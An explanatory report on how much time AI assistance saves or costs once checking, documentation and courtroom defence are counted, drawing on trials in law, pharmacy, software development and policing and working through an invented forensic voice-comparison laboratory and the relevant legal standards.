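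They then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and cites the relevant passage or table in the court file. In a randomised trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training, then spent up to ten minutes reviewing each case with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. This saved them about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half over the seven requirements measured in the trial.

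| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Balance is proven as of the date the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| File contains a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
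| Chain of owners of the debt is proven | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% (not significant) |
| File shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% (not significant) |

The assistant saved the most time on four requirements for which students had to search several pages for a particular fact, because a citation took them straight to it. It saved less time on the debtor's agreement, which students could look for in a narrow part of the file, and on the chain of ownership, which required more reasoning.

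The court's attorneys know the work and already spend only four minutes on a case, so they may save less time than the students did. At the assisted students' pace, the seven requirements took a little over four minutes. The assistant might therefore help the court mainly by making a four-minute review more thorough. Worledge and colleagues also found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly.

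*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that pharmacists saved a larger share of their time with AI assistance. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 prescriptions. For each prescription, one worked unaided and the other had warnings from a language model that linked each problem to the drug's package insert. With the warnings, the average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, and the share of inappropriate prescriptions that the pharmacists missed fell from 45% to 2%.

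The AI system had flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, along with 15 appropriate ones. A pharmacist could therefore glance at the other 136 without missing an inappropriate one. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may come to neglect prescriptions that the system hasn't flagged, which would be dangerous if it began to miss problems. The recorded time excludes the staff time needed to maintain the system. It also excludes the 15 to 30 seconds that the system needed per prescription, because it had processed them all in advance.

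Specialists who search medical research for evidence may benefit in a similar way. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that helps specialists select studies and extract data, and links the extracted data to its place in the source. In a pilot study, experts who used it spent 44.2% less time selecting studies and 63.4% less time extracting data. They also found more of the relevant studies and extracted the data more accurately.

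### Whose time is the saving measured against?

All of these savings are relative to a person working alone. The baseline for the interaction cost is the best alternative, and in the court and pharmacy studies the AI system alone was more accurate than the unaided people and took none of their time during the review.

This changes the result considerably for the pharmacists. The AI system alone classified 198 of the 213 prescriptions correctly and the team classified 207, a gross gain of nine. The assisted reviews took 239 minutes, about 27 minutes of pharmacist time for each additional correct decision. That may well be a good use of time if it makes a prescription safer. But assisted review adds 239 minutes of work for a hospital that is free to rely on the AI system alone, and saves 258 minutes for one that needs a pharmacist to review every prescription.

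In the default judgment trial, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points less accurate on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage over the assistant alone. Most of the 5.3-point improvement therefore came from the assistant, which was already more accurate than the students, and the gross gain from adding the students was only about one point.

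### Tasks that became slower

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, physicians who used GPT-4 spent 119 seconds longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning, according to Lijo's summary. Two extra minutes is little for a single difficult decision, but it adds up to more than three hours over 100 patients. Whether the better reasoning justifies the extra time depends on how many harmful errors it prevents, which the trial's scores do not measure.

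In an experiment for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that AI slowed software developers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). After colleagues had reviewed the code, developers spent another 14.9 minutes on corrections with AI and 9.7 without it, although this difference was not statistically significant.

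The developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed were off by about 40 percentage points, so an institution can't rely on its experts' impressions of the time they save. The average slowdown also doesn't show how many tasks AI shortened. Lijo re-analysed the data and found that the share could be anywhere from 3% to 82%, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The slowdown was 24% rather than 19% when he compared total hours, which gives long tasks more weight.

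These developers used AI systems from early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer systems, starting in August 2025. The repeat covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new participants, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

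METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part for the same reason, and lower pay may also have discouraged some. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most.

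A later pilot avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task and an AI system. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI system. Those who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Newer AI systems can therefore save people much more time than older ones, at least when people can check a result by running the program and timing it. No one worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either system saves overall.

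### When the checking falls to someone else

An AI system can save its user time but take up more of the reviewer's time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double their output with AI. After ten months, the number of code changes per developer had nearly doubled, and the number that each reviewer had to handle had doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

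The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, so the company may have been reviewing too much before. But *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found clearer drawbacks across 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the code needed revision. The number of completed pieces of work showed no statistically significant increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

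A forensic laboratory could have the same problem if AI helped its examiners finish more comparisons or write longer reports. The colleagues who check this work would have more to read, and they might be in shorter supply than the examiners.

### What makes an answer quick to check

AI assistance saves the most time when people can verify an answer faster than they could produce it, which Worledge and colleagues suggest as a guide to where AI will help. A student may need several minutes to find the date of a debtor's last payment in a 55-page file, but only seconds to confirm it once the assistant has highlighted the sentence. A pharmacist can likewise check a warning against the relevant lines of a package insert. But a physician has to think through much of a patient's case to judge whether treatment advice is right, because there is no single line to look up.

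This is plausible, but no study described here tested it by changing only how easy the answers were to verify. The studies also differed in the participants' experience, the AI systems used and the effort people put into checking. The law students and the pharmacists were inexperienced, while METR's first group of developers knew their projects thoroughly and had less to gain from help.

An explanation doesn't necessarily make an answer easier to check. Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely help people working with an AI system do better than either would alone, and that they are useful when they let people verify an answer. A plausible explanation for a wrong answer can make people trust it more. With this in mind, Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant to find supporting passages first and then write its recommendation from them. They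 also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting by an AI system cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights keep readers in the original document, which they would have to go back to in order to check a summary.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) showed in experiments that people decide how much to check by weighing the effort against what is at stake. In Lijo's terms, a shorter search time κ lowers the threshold q†, so more AI output becomes worth checking and fewer errors go unnoticed. A laboratory that can't spend more time on checking may therefore gain more from output that is easier to check than from warning its staff to be careful.

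A voice comparison tool's result is hard to check. Clarice can quickly check some of the tool's inputs, such as whether she loaded the right recordings, how much speech they contain and whether they fall within the validated conditions. But the likelihood ratio is a single number, and no passage in the recording proves it right or wrong. To judge whether a ratio of 1,000 is too high, she would have to compare the voices herself, which takes about as long as working without the tool.

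### Review in forensic laboratories

Clarice, like other examiners who use automatic systems, also compares the voices herself. A tool can save an examiner time only if it replaces part of her work. If she still does the full comparison, she spends extra time running the tool, checking its result and explaining any difference from her own.

Laboratories also review examiners' work whether or not the examiners use AI. In verification, a second examiner looks at the same evidence and decides whether the first examiner's conclusion is right. In blind verification, the second examiner does this without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. In a technical review, a qualified colleague reads the notes and report to check whether they support the conclusion. Blind verification should take the longest, since the second examiner has to repeat most of the comparison. A technical review should take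 less time, but it can catch only errors that show up in the notes or report.

The following invented figures illustrate how such procedures limit the time AI can save. Suppose a comparison takes the first examiner 300 minutes, blind verification another 300 and technical review 60, for a total of 660. A tool that halved the first examiner's time would shorten the whole process by 23%. A tool that replaced her would still leave 360 minutes of review, so the laboratory could work at most 1.8 times as fast. If she kept doing the full comparison and spent 40 minutes reconciling it with the tool's result, as in the invented laboratory, the total would rise to 700 minutes before any extra documentation.

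Verification would be faster if it were not blind, partly because a second examiner who knows that a trusted colleague and a well-tested tool agree will expect few errors and may look less carefully. Lijo's AI reviewer made the same mistake when it was given an error rate that was too low. Fully independent second comparisons were already rare in Gold and French's survey.

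## What must be written down when an expert uses AI in a legal setting?

An examiner who checks a tool's result also has to record how she checked it. Courts need legal-grade documentation, meaning a record complete enough for an opposing expert to reconstruct and challenge how she reached her conclusion. Osborne explains in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that outsiders must be able to find out who did what and why, as well as the expert's assumptions and the limits of her opinion. In the invented laboratory, documentation takes 50 of the 102 extra minutes in an average reconciled case, more than the extra analysis.

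### What goes into one case file

Suppose the invented laboratory receives a robbery call with 18 seconds of speech and a police interview with a suspect. The examiner first compares the voices without knowing the tool's result. She finds moderate support for two different speakers, mainly because the caller's voice is much higher. She saves this conclusion with the date and time.

The examiner's notes also have to show how she reached her result. Even measuring pitch involves a series of decisions, as Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023) explain in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*. She decides whether the recording is good enough to measure, which stretches of speech to include and how to allow for shouting or whispering. She also chooses the software, its settings and whether to report an average or a range. Another expert who made different choices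 could get a different result.

She then prepares the recordings for the tool. In the file, she identifies the originals and the edited copies, and records what she cut out, how much speech remained and why she thinks the recordings fall within the validated conditions. She also lists the software version, the settings and the reference recordings that represent the relevant population. Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, points out that the version a court hears about may differ from the one researchers tested. Steps such as cleaning the data or setting a threshold can also determine the result, yet AI evidence usually lacks the strict chain-of-custody record that accompanies physical evidence.

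The tool gives a likelihood ratio of 200 in favour of the same speaker. The examiner records this number in the file, along with any warnings from the software and the results of any other runs. If she had tried three extracts from the call and kept only one result, nobody could tell whether she had picked the one she preferred.

The hypothetical laboratory would have this on file anyway, because it obtains both results in every case. The extra documentation starts when the two results disagree. The examiner notes how they differ and rechecks that she loaded the right recordings and that they suit the tool. She listens to the call again and realises that she underestimated how loudly the caller was speaking. Raising the voice also raises its pitch, so the difference in pitch means less than she thought. She changes her conclusion to weak support for the same speaker, explains why and corrects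 the draft report. A second examiner reads the explanation, listens to the passages it refers to and adds signed notes.

The table divides the 50 minutes among these entries.

| Extra entry (invented minutes) | Examiner keeps her conclusion | Examiner changes her conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| How the two results differ | 5 | 5 |
| Second check of the recordings and validated conditions | 10 | 10 |
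| Reasons for the final conclusion | 10 | 20 |
| Corrections to the draft report | 0 | 10 |
| Second examiner's notes | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 55 |

If the examiner overrules the tool in 15 of the 60 disagreements and follows it in the other 45, the average is 50 minutes.

### Why a changed conclusion needs more explanation

An examiner who keeps her conclusion when the tool disagrees can rely on reasons already in the file, and only has to add why the tool may be wrong. If she changes her conclusion, she has to explain why she reached the first one, what was wrong with it and why the second is better.

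She also has to show whether the recording or the tool's score changed her mind. Suppose her second examination of the voices yields evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the same speaker. If this evidence is independent of what the tool measured, a court can multiply it by the tool's ratio of 200 to get 1,000. But if she changed her mind only because she saw the tool's score, her opinion adds no evidence and the combined ratio stays at 200. A report that presented her and the tool as two agreeing sources would then count the tool's result twice.

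Osborne asks whether experts who use AI can describe how it influenced their thinking, which is difficult to do from memory months later. The best evidence of that influence is the conclusion an expert saved before seeing the AI's score. It takes a minute to save, and she can't create it afterwards.

Another review cycle would add a similar set of entries and an explanation of why the first cycle wasn't enough. Later cycles usually find fewer errors but take about as long to document, so they tend to be less worthwhile.

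### Costs that come with the tool

Some documentation belongs to the tool rather than to a case. Before using it, a laboratory has to validate it with recordings of known origin. The laboratory also has to check it again after updates, train examiners and enter them in proficiency tests, where they analyse test cases whose answers the organisers know. The average cost per case is then:

cost per case = time spent on the case + (yearly time spent on the system / cases a year)

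Suppose a tool needs 250 hours of staff time a year: 100 for the initial validation (300 hours spread over three years), 60 for revalidation after an update, 40 for training and 50 for proficiency tests. These figures are also invented. The hours per case depend heavily on the number of cases.

| Cases a year | System cost per case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the invented laboratory) | 15 minutes |
| 175 (the busiest respondent in Gold and French's survey) | 86 minutes |
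| 40 (about the average respondent) | 375 minutes |

A small provider would spend less on training and proficiency tests because it has fewer examiners. Validation is harder to scale down, since a tool needs about the same number of test recordings no matter how often the provider uses it.

Most of these hours are not part of the interaction cost, because a laboratory that reported the tool's result alone would still have to validate the tool. But using the examiner and the tool together is a different method from using the tool alone, so a laboratory that wants to claim the team is more accurate has to test the team.

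Confirming a small gain is close to impossible. To have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory would need about 68 cases in which the team's answer differed from the tool's. The answers differ in only 15 of every 1,000 cases (ten corrected errors and five new ones), so the laboratory would need around 4,500 test comparisons. If each took five hours, as in the previous section's example, one examiner would need more than 13 years. A laboratory can realistically check that its team isn't much worse than the tool, but it can rarely show that the team is half a percentage point better.

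After a software update, staff can run the old test recordings through the new version overnight, but the examiner's part of a joint test takes as long as it did the first time. If the new version gives nearly the same likelihood ratios as the old one, the laboratory can reasonably argue that its earlier joint results still apply. If the ratios differ, it needs new joint tests.

The examiner's own method also needs validation. Kirchhübel and colleagues argue that this method is inseparable from the person who applies it, so laboratories should validate it by testing the examiner. Validating every feature of speech separately would be a "mammoth task", and many features have no known true value to compare a measurement with. They also report that in 2023, about five sole practitioners and one company with four full-time analysts did all the voice comparison for British courts. Someone who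 works alone has no colleague to set a test or repeat a comparison blind. German police laboratories, by contrast, take part in joint exercises, which lets them share the cost.

### What laboratory standards require

The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, already covers much of this file. A laboratory's technical records must contain enough information for someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. They must identify who did the work and who checked it, and staff must record observations when they make them. If someone amends a record, the laboratory must keep both versions, with the date of the change and the name of the person responsible, so an examiner who changes her conclusion must leave the first one on record.

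The standard also requires a laboratory to authorise, document and validate changes to its software before using them. If the laboratory changes a validated method, it must check whether the change affects the earlier validation and, if it does, validate the method again.

ISO 21043 is a newer series of standards written specifically for forensic science. Its parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. ISO/IEC 17025 deals mostly with producing a reliable result, while ISO 21043 also covers how an expert gets from a result to an opinion. Most of the extra explanation for a human-AI team concerns the step from result to opinion.

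In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory Code of Practice has applied since October 2023. It requires providers of the forensic activities it covers to validate their methods and show that their staff are competent. A court may take a breach into account, though a breach is not itself an offence. As Kirchhübel and colleagues noted of the draft, the Code covers so many disciplines that it can't explain what validation means for an expert who compares voices by ear. Practitioners have to work that out themselves, which is another burden that falls hardest on a small field.

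These standards specify what a laboratory must record about the steps it takes, so it has to document an extra review cycle only if it carries one out. They don't require it to keep reconciling results until the team is as accurate as possible.

### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for biometric identification and law enforcement. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement. For AI systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

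One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that explain how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. Types of system on the market before the new date get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. This could give providers a reason to put off improvements.

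Providers will have to build systems that log events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* will require organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers will also have to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would often be too short for a criminal case. With a backlog like Tennessee's for firearms evidence, a laboratory that deleted its logs after six months would usually have none left by the time it reported.

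The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from security footage. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so whether a police laboratory needs the second person depends partly on its country.

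Police who search recorded material in this way must also document each use in the police file, whatever its purpose. They must report their use to the authorities every year, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the output.

The two-person rule probably doesn't cover the comparison in the example. The Act's definitions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describe biometric identification as comparing a person's data with data on individuals in a database, but the examiner compares one caller with one suspect. A search for the caller's voice among thousands of stored voices would fit the definition much better. Annex III also lists AI systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, so the tool may count as high-risk even if the two-person rule doesn't apply.

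### Does AI make police reports faster to write?

If AI could write the record, documentation might no longer take much of an expert's time. The best evidence comes from police reports, which officers write in large numbers and lawyers later scrutinise. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit and approve. Axon has publicised a claim by an officer in Fort Collins, Colorado, that the program cut report-writing time by 82%.

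*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the program with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The trial assigned 42 officers to use the program and 43 to write reports as usual. The police computer system recorded when officers opened each report and when they submitted it for review. Across 755 reports, the program had no statistically significant effect on the time taken. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

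Reports had previously taken 54.6 minutes on average, so an 82% saving would have been about 45 minutes. The trial would almost certainly have detected a saving that large, but it can't rule out a small one. The researchers calculated that about 700 reports would be enough to detect a difference of ten minutes, but they treated the reports as independent, although each officer wrote about nine. Because some officers write faster than others, 755 reports from 85 people contain less information than 755 from different people. The time between opening and submitting a report may also include interruptions.

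Techdirt reported that officers spent much of their time removing irrelevant material from the drafts, correcting mistakes and adding important facts the program had missed. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," said Barter, a lieutenant in the department. Most officers still believed the program had made them faster, much as METR's software developers misjudged their own speed.

According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the 82% figure rested on officers' own estimates. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers using a different system also estimated their own savings, at 21.9 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time. Fort Collins police found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, KQED reported. That comparison wasn't randomised, so officers may have used the program mainly for simpler incidents.

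Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports, after a three-month trial. EFF, a digital rights organisation, reported that reviewing the drafts took up time officers had saved on writing. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes AI-written police reports, quotes Adams's summary of more recent research. The summary includes a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which another AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

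The ACLU also describes a newer study in which 92 experienced police supervisors rated the quality of 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors couldn't tell which reports involved AI, and overall they rated the two groups about equally. But they gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks for accuracy, enough to move an average report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. This is weak evidence that those reports were less accurate, because the supervisors were judging how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how accurate it was. They also rated five qualities, so at least one difference this large could arise by chance up to about a fifth of the time.

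The Manchester trial took place in 2024 with a program built on GPT-4, and current AI systems are far more capable. A better draft would need fewer corrections, but the officer would still have to check it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found the same problem when three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 patients. The physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own work but reported no significant time savings. The paper attributes this to their legal and professional responsibility for the contents, which required them to verify everything.

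California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to adopt a policy under which any report written wholly or partly with AI discloses this and names the program. The officer must sign a statement that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which video or audio it drew on.

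Keeping the draft should take very little effort, because software can store it automatically. The draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer added, removed or left unchanged. But the law doesn't require the officer to explain each change, so she may have to do so from memory if the case reaches a hearing.

### Can software write the record itself?

Software can produce much of the examiner's file. It can log the recordings, the software version, the settings, every run and every result, with exact times and the user's name, more reliably than a busy person taking notes. For the two-person check in the EU AI Act, a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) states that it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The recital adds that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

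For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least four items, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

These entries show that two people confirmed a match, but not what they looked at or why they agreed. The second person may have looked carefully at both photographs or simply clicked a button after seeing a colleague's name. Osborne warns that human oversight can become symbolic in this way. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists more useful evidence of oversight, including the named reviewer's authority, what should trigger an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

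In the robbery case, too, a log could show that the examiner replayed four seconds of the call eleven times and then changed her conclusion, but not that she changed it because the caller was speaking loudly. A language model might correctly suggest that reason from her notes, but it might also produce a convincing reason that she never had, and she would have to defend it under oath.

Omissions are harder to find than inventions, because an examiner can check each sentence of a draft against the file but has to go through the file itself to discover a missing fact. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, cites a test in which an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented something in two of 100 clinical summaries and left something relevant out of 25. People also omit things. In another test, physicians left out an average of 0.86 items per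 hospital discharge summary, fewer than the 1.75 left out by an older OpenAI model.

Hudon recommends using AI for tasks that an expert can check and undo, such as transcribing interviews, indexing documents and putting events in order. The expert should write the reasoning and the opinion. This division of work also suits voice comparison, because a transcript or a list of software settings is much faster to verify than an account of why an expert changed her mind.

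Suppose that software in the invented laboratory writes the entry on how the two results differ and does half the work of rechecking the recordings and correcting the report. Documentation then falls from 35 to 25 minutes when the examiner keeps her conclusion, and from 55 to 40 when she changes it. The average falls from 50 minutes to about 36, and the total extra time per reconciled case from 102 minutes to 88. Most of the remaining documentation time is spent on the examiner's reasons and the second examiner's notes.

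## What does it cost to defend an AI-assisted conclusion in court?

A challenge in court can take an examiner days of work, but most cases never lead to one, so the average time per case is small. In the invented laboratory, extra testimony work takes only 12 of the 102 extra minutes in a reconciled case. That average can rise quickly if teamwork makes a challenge more likely, or if the other side wants to examine the software.

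### How courts test an expert's conclusion

Before an expert testifies, a judge may hold a hearing without the jury to decide whether her evidence is admissible. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this decision. The side that calls the expert must show that her testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on enough facts or data, and that she applied reliable methods reliably. Courts in some states instead consider whether specialists generally accept the method.

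If the judge admits the evidence, the expert first answers questions from the side that called her. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines her in front of the jury. The lawyer may only need to show that she can't explain how she reached her conclusion, and doesn't have to prove it wrong.

The examiner in the robbery case changed her conclusion after the tool disagreed with it, because she realised how loudly the caller was speaking. A defence lawyer would probably ask why she hadn't noticed the shouting the first time. A harder question would be whether she would have listened again if the tool had agreed with her. If the laboratory reconciles only disagreements, she would not have, and the lawyer could argue that the tool's output determined which of her judgements she reconsidered.

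If she had kept her first conclusion, the prosecution might ask why she overruled a tool that is right in 96% of cases. She has a good answer if the laboratory has recorded how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the examiner. It is right in only 35 of 60 such cases, or 58%, so the 96% figure overstates how far she should trust it in a disagreement.

### Which analysts have to appear

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used signed laboratory certificates instead of live testimony to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the analysts who sign such certificates are witnesses, so a defendant can insist on cross-examining them.

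Justice Kennedy, who dissented, estimated how often analysts could have to testify. Philadelphia prosecuted 25,000 drug crimes in 2007 and had 18 drug analysts. If 95% of the cases ended in guilty pleas and an analyst testified in all the others, each analyst would testify in more than 69 trials a year. Each of Cleveland's six analysts would testify in 117. The majority considered these fears exaggerated because several states already gave defendants this right and their courts still functioned, and because defence lawyers often accept laboratory results that they have no reason to dispute. A state may also require defendants to ask for the analyst before the trial, so that she doesn't have to attend if nobody asks for her.

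In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so a colleague gave an opinion based on her notes and report. The Supreme Court held that when an expert passes on an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, the jury is asked to accept those statements as true. The defendant then has a right to cross-examine the absent analyst if her statements were "testimonial", which roughly means that she made them for use in a prosecution. The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether they were.

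Courts still disagree about whether an expert may rely on an absent colleague's report without telling the jury what it contains. Most appear to forbid this as well, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Judge Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. The committee counted 88 decisions citing *Smith* in about six months. It is waiting for the Supreme Court to settle the question before it considers changing the rule on what experts may rely on.

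These decisions make it riskier to involve more people in a case. In the invented laboratory, a second examiner signs notes on every reconciled case. If the first examiner tells a jury that her colleague agreed with her, the defence can argue that it should be able to question the colleague too. The laboratory could leave the second opinion out of the testimony, but then the jury wouldn't learn about one of the main safeguards.

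Staff turnover can add to the expert time required. If the first examiner leaves before the trial, a colleague may have to repeat the comparison to give an opinion of her own, which would take 300 minutes at the invented figures used earlier. Running the tool again would take much less time. A likelihood ratio is also not a person's statement. Furman notes that the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out second-hand statements, probably doesn't apply to an AI system's output, because nobody can cross-examine the system. The need for a particular person to be available at trial, perhaps years later, therefore comes mainly from the human contribution to a human-AI team.

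The right to confront an analyst is an American rule, and other countries can be more flexible. For example, a court in England and Wales can allow an expert's written report to be used without the expert testifying.

### The work behind a day in court

Most of the work takes place before the examiner testifies. Laboratories receive pretrial motions and requests for documents and meetings with prosecutors, according to *Time Between Return of Evidence and Trial Completion*, a training page from Florida International University. The documents may include the case notes, every result from the software and the validation records. In England and Wales, the judge can also direct the two sides' experts to discuss the case and write a statement of what they agree and disagree on.

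The examiner then has to wait to testify, because judges often want all witnesses present when proceedings begin, even those who won't testify until later in the day. If her laboratory is near the courthouse, she may be able to wait at work, but she can't start a long analysis because the court may call her at short notice. FIU's *Limiting Courtroom Waiting Time for Laboratory Personnel* points out that casework slows down while she waits and the backlog may grow.

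A laboratory can estimate the average cost per case by multiplying two numbers:

expected testimony cost = probability of a challenge × hours that a challenge takes

The interaction cost should include only what teamwork adds to the cost of defending a conclusion in court. The table divides the hypothetical laboratory's four extra hours among the stages of a challenge. All the hours are invented.

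| Stage | One result reported | Reconciled conclusion | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents and answering requests | 1.0 h | 2.0 h | 1.0 h |
| Meetings with lawyers | 1.0 h | 1.5 h | 0.5 h |
| Preparation | 3.0 h | 5.0 h | 2.0 h |
| Travel and waiting | 4.0 h | 4.0 h | 0 h |
| Testimony | 1.0 h | 1.5 h | 0.5 h |
| Total | 10.0 h | 14.0 h | 4.0 h |

Travel and waiting add no extra time because the examiner would have had to go to court anyway. Two of the four extra hours are preparation, as she has to be ready to explain two results and the choice between them. With a 5% chance of a challenge, the four hours average out to 12 minutes per reconciled case.

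This assumes that reconciliation doesn't affect how often a challenge happens. Suppose instead that a recorded disagreement leads defence lawyers to bring more challenges, raising the chance of one from 5% to 8%. The expected time then rises from 30 minutes (5% of 10 hours) to about 67 minutes (8% of 14 hours). Reconciliation now adds 37 minutes rather than 12, mostly because the laboratory faces more challenges, each taking the full 14 hours.

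Teamwork could also save time in court. If a well-explained conclusion discouraged weak challenges, lowering the probability of a challenge from 5% to 3%, the expected time would drop to about 25 minutes, five less than without reconciliation. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is more common.

### Few trials but many records

Only about 2% of defendants in US federal criminal cases went to trial in the 2022 fiscal year, while about 90% pleaded guilty. Courts dismissed most of the other cases. Even at trial, the defence may accept the laboratory's result and dispute something else, such as whether the defendant acted in self-defence.

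An examiner still has to document each case as if it might go to trial, because she doesn't know which ones will and can't reconstruct the record later. The invented laboratory spends 50 extra minutes documenting each reconciled case, and 5% of those cases lead to a challenge. That works out to 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, of extra documentation per challenged case, which is more than four times the extra time spent on court work for that case.

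The other records are still useful, because a defendant may rely on the laboratory's report when deciding whether to plead guilty, and a defence lawyer can decide from a clear file that a challenge would be pointless. But an institution that counted only hours in court would miss most of the cost of being prepared to testify.

There are few figures on testimony. The FIU pages describe delays but give no hours, and Justice Kennedy's numbers were projections that assumed an analyst would testify at every drug trial. Conviction statistics show how many cases go to trial, but not how many laboratory experts testify or how long they wait. To know its own costs, a laboratory would have to record its summonses, cancelled appearances and hours away from casework.

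### When the defence wants to see the software

In some cases the defence challenges the software as well as the expert. The best-known disputes concern probabilistic genotyping, in which software calculates a likelihood ratio for a mixture of several people's DNA. Clarice's tool produces the same kind of number, and an analyst would find either one just as hard to check by hand.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the prosecution relied on a program called TrueAllele. The defence asked for its source code so that an expert could look for faults before an admissibility hearing. The developer treated the code as a trade secret and would allow an inspection only under strict conditions. It also argued that reading the roughly 170,000 lines would be impractical because it would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour.

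The trial judge refused access to the code, but the appeal court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code may have it examined under an order that protects the developer's secrets. The ruling also covered records of testing, reported faults and changes to the program. In many cases these records may be more useful than the code, because an expert can use them to find the parts most likely to contain errors. An expert looking for a specific fault would not need to read every line at the pace the developer assumed.

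Other courts have taken a different view. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court held that a defendant's right to confront witnesses didn't include access to TrueAllele's source code, partly because the developer had testified and faced cross-examination. A laboratory can't assume that other courts will accept a procedure because one court did.

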